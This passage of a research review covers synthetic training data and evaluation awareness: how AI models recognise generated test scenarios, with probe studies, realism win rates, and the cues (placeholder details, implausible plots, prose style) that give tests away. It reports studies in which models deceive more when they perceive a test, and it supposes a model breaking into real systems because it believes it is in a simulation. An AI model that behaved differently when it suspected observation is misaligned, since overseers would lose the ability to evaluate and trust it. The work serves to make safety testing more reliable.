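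A predictable label doesn't prove that a safety system relies on the clue. Every unsafe AgentDojo step, and 37% of the safe ones, came with a tag that marks outside content. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded this tag in 64 steps and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether to block each action. It blocked 8.3 percentage points fewer of them. When they replaced the tools' names with meaningless ones, it blocked 11.5 points more. All the changes concerned safe actions, and it still blocked every unsafe one. GPT-5.6 Luna's decisions hardly changed with either edit. (Whether a model under test also recognises the test from such clues is a separate question, which the next section covers.)

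A dataset with obvious tells can still be useful for training. The generated patents in *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) named their own categories about twice as often as real patents did, but most of the benefit of training on them remained when those names were masked. The classifier also didn't improve most on the categories that the generated patents named unusually often.

### Attempts to widen variety

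Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, tested several ways to make characters' names more varied. They had 20 models write stories around five pictograms and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

Σ *cᵢ*(*cᵢ* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

Here *cᵢ* is the number of characters with name *i*, and *N* is the number of all named characters. If four of ten characters are Eliases and the other six have different names, the chance is (4 × 3)/(10 × 9), or 13%. The table splits this chance into names that a model already favoured and names that became common only under the new method:

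| Method | Old favourites | New favourites | Total | Real first names, English stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 commonest names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Reviewer that requests changes | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Tracking and rejecting names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 44% |

Asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't work. The chance of a shared name rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase was small enough that it could be due to luck. The ban worked much better, but the models began overusing other names, such as Hemlock for Google's Gemma, and invented many that appear in no register. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that a ban only moves the problem. That seems too harsh, since the total fell by more than three quarters, but the loss of real names is a serious drawback.

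In the most successful method, the model writes a story with placeholders for names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program chooses a set whose names haven't been common in the model's earlier stories. The placeholders and proposals alone reduced the chance of a shared name by 89%, and tracking earlier names raised the reduction to 95%. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Its lead over the reviewer is less secure than it looks in the table, which counts "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different names. On first names alone, the two methods scored 1.0% and 1.1%.

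More varied names don't make the plots more varied. General requests for originality had some effect on the ideas in metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues told models, for example, that they were poets known for startling imagery. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly increase. Changing how the program picks tokens seems to do less. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method designed for variety, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

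Using several generators may not add much variety in content. The models in Jiang's study gave similar answers, and all four models in Hamilton and Mimno's study wrote about lighthouses. Different generators can also produce the same clues to the label. Proebsting and Poliak found that 50 telltale words from one model's hypotheses helped to predict the labels of another model's hypotheses.

Giving the model outside material to write about may do more to vary content. In a companion study that Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe, 71% of stories written without pictograms were near-duplicates, compared with 38% of those written with them. The five pictograms determined much of each plot, which left the models fewer choices.

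Filtering out items with obvious clues can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every false hypothesis that contains "no". The word would then appear mostly in the other two kinds of hypothesis and become a clue to those instead. They suggest balancing such words across the labels.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for harmful prompts, builds this balance into the generation step. The model gets a realistic prompt to imitate in length, tone and vocabulary, then writes a harmful request and a harmless twin together, in the same style but with different intent. In the invented example above, "detailed" would then tend to appear in both twins and would be a poor indicator of harm. A test like the one in *Judging by the Cover* could check whether the twins still differ in length or other surface features.

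## Whether AI models recognise generated tests

Developers also use generated scenarios to test how a model behaves when it could do harm. One model might invent a company, its files and a user, and the model being tested then works there as an assistant. If it recognises the scenario as a test, it may behave differently from how it would in a real company. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it.

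Machine-written prose can spoil a test in this way only if the model notices that the text is machine-written, concludes from this that it is being tested, and then behaves differently. Each step can fail. A model may recognise a chatbot's style but assume the text is an email that an employee drafted with a chatbot, or it may suspect a test and behave as usual.

### Recognising machine-written text

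Models can be very good at recognising machine-written text when asked. As described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it could recognise its own family's writing as well as that of others. But those texts were complete stories and articles. In a test scenario, the generated messages may be only a few words long, and nobody asks the model who wrote them.

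A model can also fail to recognise text generated by its own family of models. For *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) generated transcripts of business meetings. One model revised each draft up to five times while another, the judge, tried to tell it from a real transcript. In early runs, both models came from the same family, and after a single revision the judge mistook the transcripts for real ones, although obvious signs of generation remained. The researchers give no figures for these runs. They then switched to a judge from a different company.

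### Asking models whether they are in a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models can recognise tests. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the study used 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources. Nine leading models read the transcripts and answered five fixed questions about whether each came from a test. The best AUROC for telling tests from real use was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives a human upper bound of about 0.92.

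Li and colleagues ran a similar study with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because a question that worked well for one could work badly for another. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models.

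Most of this isn't evidence about generated scenarios. Many of the tests were short exam questions, while much of the real use was coding, so a model could score well just by recognising exam questions. Li and colleagues also collected transcripts from Petri, an open-source testing tool in which one model, the auditor, plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's actions. Of the 13 kinds of test they compared, Petri's looked least like tests to the models. Even so, 91% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers about these transcripts were "test", as were 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 62% of GPT-5.4's.

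Models also often mistake real work for a test. Six models judged real coding sessions, though with different questions, and answered "test" about half the time. The rate was similar whether the assistant in the session came from the judge's own model family (49.8%) or another (52.1%).

The wording of the question also affects the answers. For two sets of benchmark tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never said the purpose was to measure its performance, but it nearly always said the tasks came from a benchmark. All of these figures depend on models answering honestly, which nobody has tested.

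### Awareness that models mention unprompted

A model that identifies a test when asked may not have thought of it during the task, since the question itself suggests the idea. Researchers therefore also look for unprompted remarks about testing, mostly in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results for two versions of Claude from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models:

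| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model may have recognised tests more often, even though it made fewer unprompted remarks about them.

Unprompted remarks about being tested can also become more common during training. Li and colleagues report, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention another model that remarked on being tested so often that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on it.

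Some of these remarks are false alarms. Donnelly and colleagues examined the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Suspicion of a test appeared in 14.0% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and in 9.5% of its answers to messages from real users. Some of those users may have been trying to trick the model, so some of the suspicions about their messages may have been correct.

### Reading awareness from internal activations

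Because a model might recognise a test without saying so, researchers also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer separated real users' messages from the items of an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. But a judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test. The probe's score also hardly predicted which answers showed awareness, with correlations below 0.19.

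A probe may also be responding to layout. Devbunova trained one on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using exam questions as the tests and chat messages as the real use. A second probe also learned from casual test dialogues and from real messages that a model had recast as exam questions. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt a test:

| Prompts | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
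| Exam questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual test dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real messages recast as exam questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had only learned to recognise exam questions. The second looks much better, but its casual tests all came from one dataset, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also uses rewritten prompts to check for such clues.

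Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the real messages in an academic tone, without the exam format, and the first probe flagged almost none of them as tests. This is little evidence about whether the model itself links machine-written prose with tests, because the probe was trained on exam questions and chat messages that were mostly written by people.

Checking such methods properly requires knowing which prompts the model took for a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to record this by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in any other way. It added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to a multiple-choice exam but to only 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench. When its instructions said it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%.

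The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the activations with ten probes and two other kinds of method, but none did so reliably. Part of the problem may be the sign itself, which appeared in at most 0.4% of answers in simulated workplace scenarios, even when the instructions said that the model was under evaluation. Before this training, the model had voiced suspicion in 13.5% of those scenarios. The sign therefore seems to miss many cases in the kind of test that most often relies on generated text.

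### Which cues give a test away

Anything that differs between tests and real work could be a cue. In this table the first example comes from a real benchmark and the others are invented:

| Cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Open statement | The task says "We will also grade your final message" |
| Format | The question has four lettered options |
| Implausible plot | An employer announces a crime, and every manager is out of reach |
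| Placeholder details | The customer's account number is 123456789 |
| Simulated tool results | A file changes its contents between two readings for no reason |
| Prose style | A hurried customer writes in polished paragraphs |

Models disagreed about whether a request for a profit-and-loss spreadsheet was a test, even though it openly mentioned grading. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the mention as decisive evidence that it was, but GPT-5.4 judged the task to be practical, reasoning that real work gets reviewed too.

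A model can recognise a test from its simulated surroundings even when the task is real. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) took the first user message from each of 50 real coding sessions and had an auditor simulate the rest. They then showed the tested model the real and simulated sessions together, both cut off before the user's second message. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 identified the simulated session more than 80% of the time, even with the better of two methods for making the simulation realistic.

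The user's words can't explain this, because both sessions began with the same message. The tools, their results and the standing instructions could all have revealed the simulation. The assistant's own style could have too, if a different model had worked on the real session.

Models occasionally remark on placeholder details and odd tool behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) reports two such remarks by Kimi K3. The model wrote that a locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism", and that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value".

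The evidence on plots is less direct. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used the tested models' own advice to make audits more realistic, the auditors wrote less dramatic stories. In an ordinary audit, GPT-5.5 monitored a power station and found falsified emissions data. Its superiors ordered it to stand down shortly before another false report was due. In the revised audit, emissions stayed within the permitted limit and the plant manager was available. This suggests that models associate dramatic plots with tests, but the revisions also changed many other things.

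Researchers have studied prose style the least. Li and colleagues came closest to testing it. They took the first message from real coding sessions and showed models either the assistant's original reply or a new reply written by the judging model itself. When GPT-5.4 had written the original replies, the judges answered "test" 72% of the time, compared with 41% when they saw their own replies to the same messages. When Claude Opus 4.5 had written the original replies, the figures were 57% and 49%.

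The assistant's reply can therefore make a real conversation look more like a test. But models wrote all of the replies, which may have differed in content as well as style, and the experiment didn't vary how the user wrote.

### Simulated users

Ahlqvist and colleagues never found an unprompted remark that an AI was simulating the user, so they left the user out of the question when they asked models to choose the more realistic of two actions. In an earlier trial, leaving the user out had seemed to do no harm, but they had little confidence in the comparison.

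The absence of such remarks doesn't show that models ignore how a simulated user writes. The style could make a test seem slightly more likely without the model giving it as a reason. The user's prose could also raise a suspicion, and the model might then mention an odd file because that is easier to point to. Some evidence is also missing, because some GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash transcripts contained neither the model's reasoning nor a summary of it.

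Some evidence suggests that user messages can make models suspect they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared cues about preferences in users' messages with similar cues in tool results. Across 15 models, the reasoning treated the task as a test in 2.7% of cases when the cue was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in a tool result. The difference was small for most models, and the study didn't measure whether the messages sounded machine-written.

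### Machine-written text in real work

Machine-written input is not strong evidence of a test, because real work contains it too. An agent at a real company may receive instructions from another agent, emails that people drafted with a chatbot, and reports written by a model. Li and colleagues dropped one of the questions that Needham and colleagues had used because it assumed that real requests always come from people. It would have mislabelled, for example, a system that automatically sends emails to a model for sorting.

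Machine-written style is stronger evidence of a test when it is much more common in tests than in real tasks. If 90% of tests and 1% of real tasks contained machine-written messages, finding one would multiply the odds that a task is a test by 90. If half of real tasks contained them, it would multiply the odds by only 1.8. The final odds also depend on how common tests are, as with a detector's flags. A model may still give the style too much weight if it learned from text written before such messages were common at work.

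Repetition across scenarios could be better evidence. If a developer reuses the same names and plots, a model trained on some of the scenarios might recognise the rest, even if each looks natural by itself.

### Making tests more realistic

The realism win rate measures how well an audit passes for real use. Researchers show a model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the audit. At 50% the model can't tell them apart, and at 0% it always picks the real one. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard a model's unprompted remarks about being tested as a lower bound on its evaluation awareness. They regard its ability to tell audits from real use when asked as closer to an upper bound.

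The researchers tried two ways to raise the rate. The first uses extra computation on each of the auditor's actions. A copy of the tested model suggests how to make the action look more like real use, the auditor revises it, and another copy chooses the most realistic version. In the main set-up, four candidate actions go through two revisions each. The second uses a deployment scaffold, the software that surrounds a model in real use. For coding tests, they ran each model inside the program that its customers use, such as Claude Code, and the auditor supplied the rest.

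| Tested model | All scenarios, ordinary audit | All scenarios, extra computation | Coding, ordinary audit | Coding, real scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model could still usually pick out the audit. The extra computation made an audit about 18 to 29 times as expensive and led some auditors away from what they were supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. The win rate rose even in audits that stayed on the subject. The scaffold's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, and it didn't reduce unprompted remarks. Using both methods together in coding tests gave the highest win rates, such as 9% for GPT-5.5.

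The tested model both advises the auditor and judges the result, so the audits might be better only by its own judgement. For the coding tests, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judged each other's audits, and the improvements remained.

The win rate isn't always a good upper bound, because a model can evidently be suspicious of tests and still be poor at telling them from real use. With an earlier version of the method, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose even the ordinary audits as more realistic in 66% of pairs, yet it voiced more suspicion during those audits than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 did.

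Lim and Neo started from real work instead. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges, steering towards a situation such as a locked file that the model might try to unlock. A judge model then compared the results with 30 other real sessions:

| Transcript | Realism win rate |
|---|---|
| Original real session | 43% |
| Real session continued by the auditor | 42% |
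| Audit built from scratch | 29% |

The continued sessions looked about as real to the judge as the originals, but each began with real work, so much of what the judge read was real. The auditor's messages alone might not pass for real. The comparison also covers only ten original sessions, and its rates aren't comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues, who used different judges and transcripts. A check of a larger set of 900 continued sessions found five in which the tested model wrote that it might be in a test and none in which it wrote that it was. The same check flagged 1 of 100 real sessions.

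Porada and colleagues tested whether people could tell their generated meeting transcripts from real ones. Their 24 participants saw pairs of 150–300-word excerpts, one real and one generated, and had to pick the generated one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right in 79.6% of 54 trials with unrefined transcripts, but in only 56.3% of 378 trials with transcripts revised as described earlier.

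The revisions were meant to remove structural tells, such as tidy storylines, perfect turn-taking and too few abandoned topics. They may not explain all of the improvement, because Claude Haiku wrote the unrefined transcripts and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted the revised ones. Models might also spot signs in a whole transcript that people miss in a short excerpt.

### Whether models behave differently

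A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because its actions have no real consequences. Donnelly and colleagues summarise experiments in which researchers changed a model's reasoning about tests or the related activations. In some, safety-relevant behaviour changed, and in one of these the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another, the answers of open models changed little or not at all.

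In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), test-like wording made the open model GPT-OSS-20B reason at greater length and more cautiously, but hardly affected its accuracy.

In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-play scenarios to sound like real requests and found a much larger effect. Across six models, the share of deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13 points. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to deceive when they perceive a test.

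But the rewriting also changed the task. One original prompt told the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a rival, and a colleague then asked about her. In the new version, a user asked for advice on making the rival look bad. A deceptive answer to the original fits the assigned role, whereas giving the advice would help someone do harm. Only 26% of the new versions counted as realistic on the researchers' own probe, up from 15%, so perceived realism is unlikely to explain the whole change in behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new versions, so machine-written prompts can seem more realistic than the ones they replace.

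The more realistic audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues have the same problem. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.6 was the shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. It refused nine times when its instructions stated this openly and the user asked for MDMA. In the realistic version, the instructions read like those of an ordinary shop and the user asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 ran the search and ranked the sellers, but a turn later it said it should have stopped at the first message. It may have complied because it was less suspicious of a test, or just because it was slower to notice the crime.

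A model could also make the opposite mistake and treat real surroundings as a test. Suppose a security test is meant to run in a simulation, but a configuration error connects it to the internet. The model might dismiss signs that it has reached a real company's systems and break into them, believing it could do no harm. More realistic tests could make this mistake more likely, because convincing surroundings would then be weaker evidence that a task is real.

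### Testing the effect of wording alone

To find out whether models recognise tests by their prose style, researchers would have to give them two versions of the same scenario. People would write the user's messages, emails and documents for one version, and models would write them for the other, using the same facts, length and layout. The plot and tool results would stay the same. Researchers could then compare how often the tested model mentions a test, how it answers when asked afterwards whether it was being tested, and what it does.

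Using several models as writers, including one from the tested model's own family, would show whether models react differently to their own style. Including real tasks in both human and machine wording would show whether machine-written prose also makes models mistake real tasks for tests.

Unprompted remarks are rare, so the experiment would need many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their rate from 2% to 4% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 independent runs of each version.
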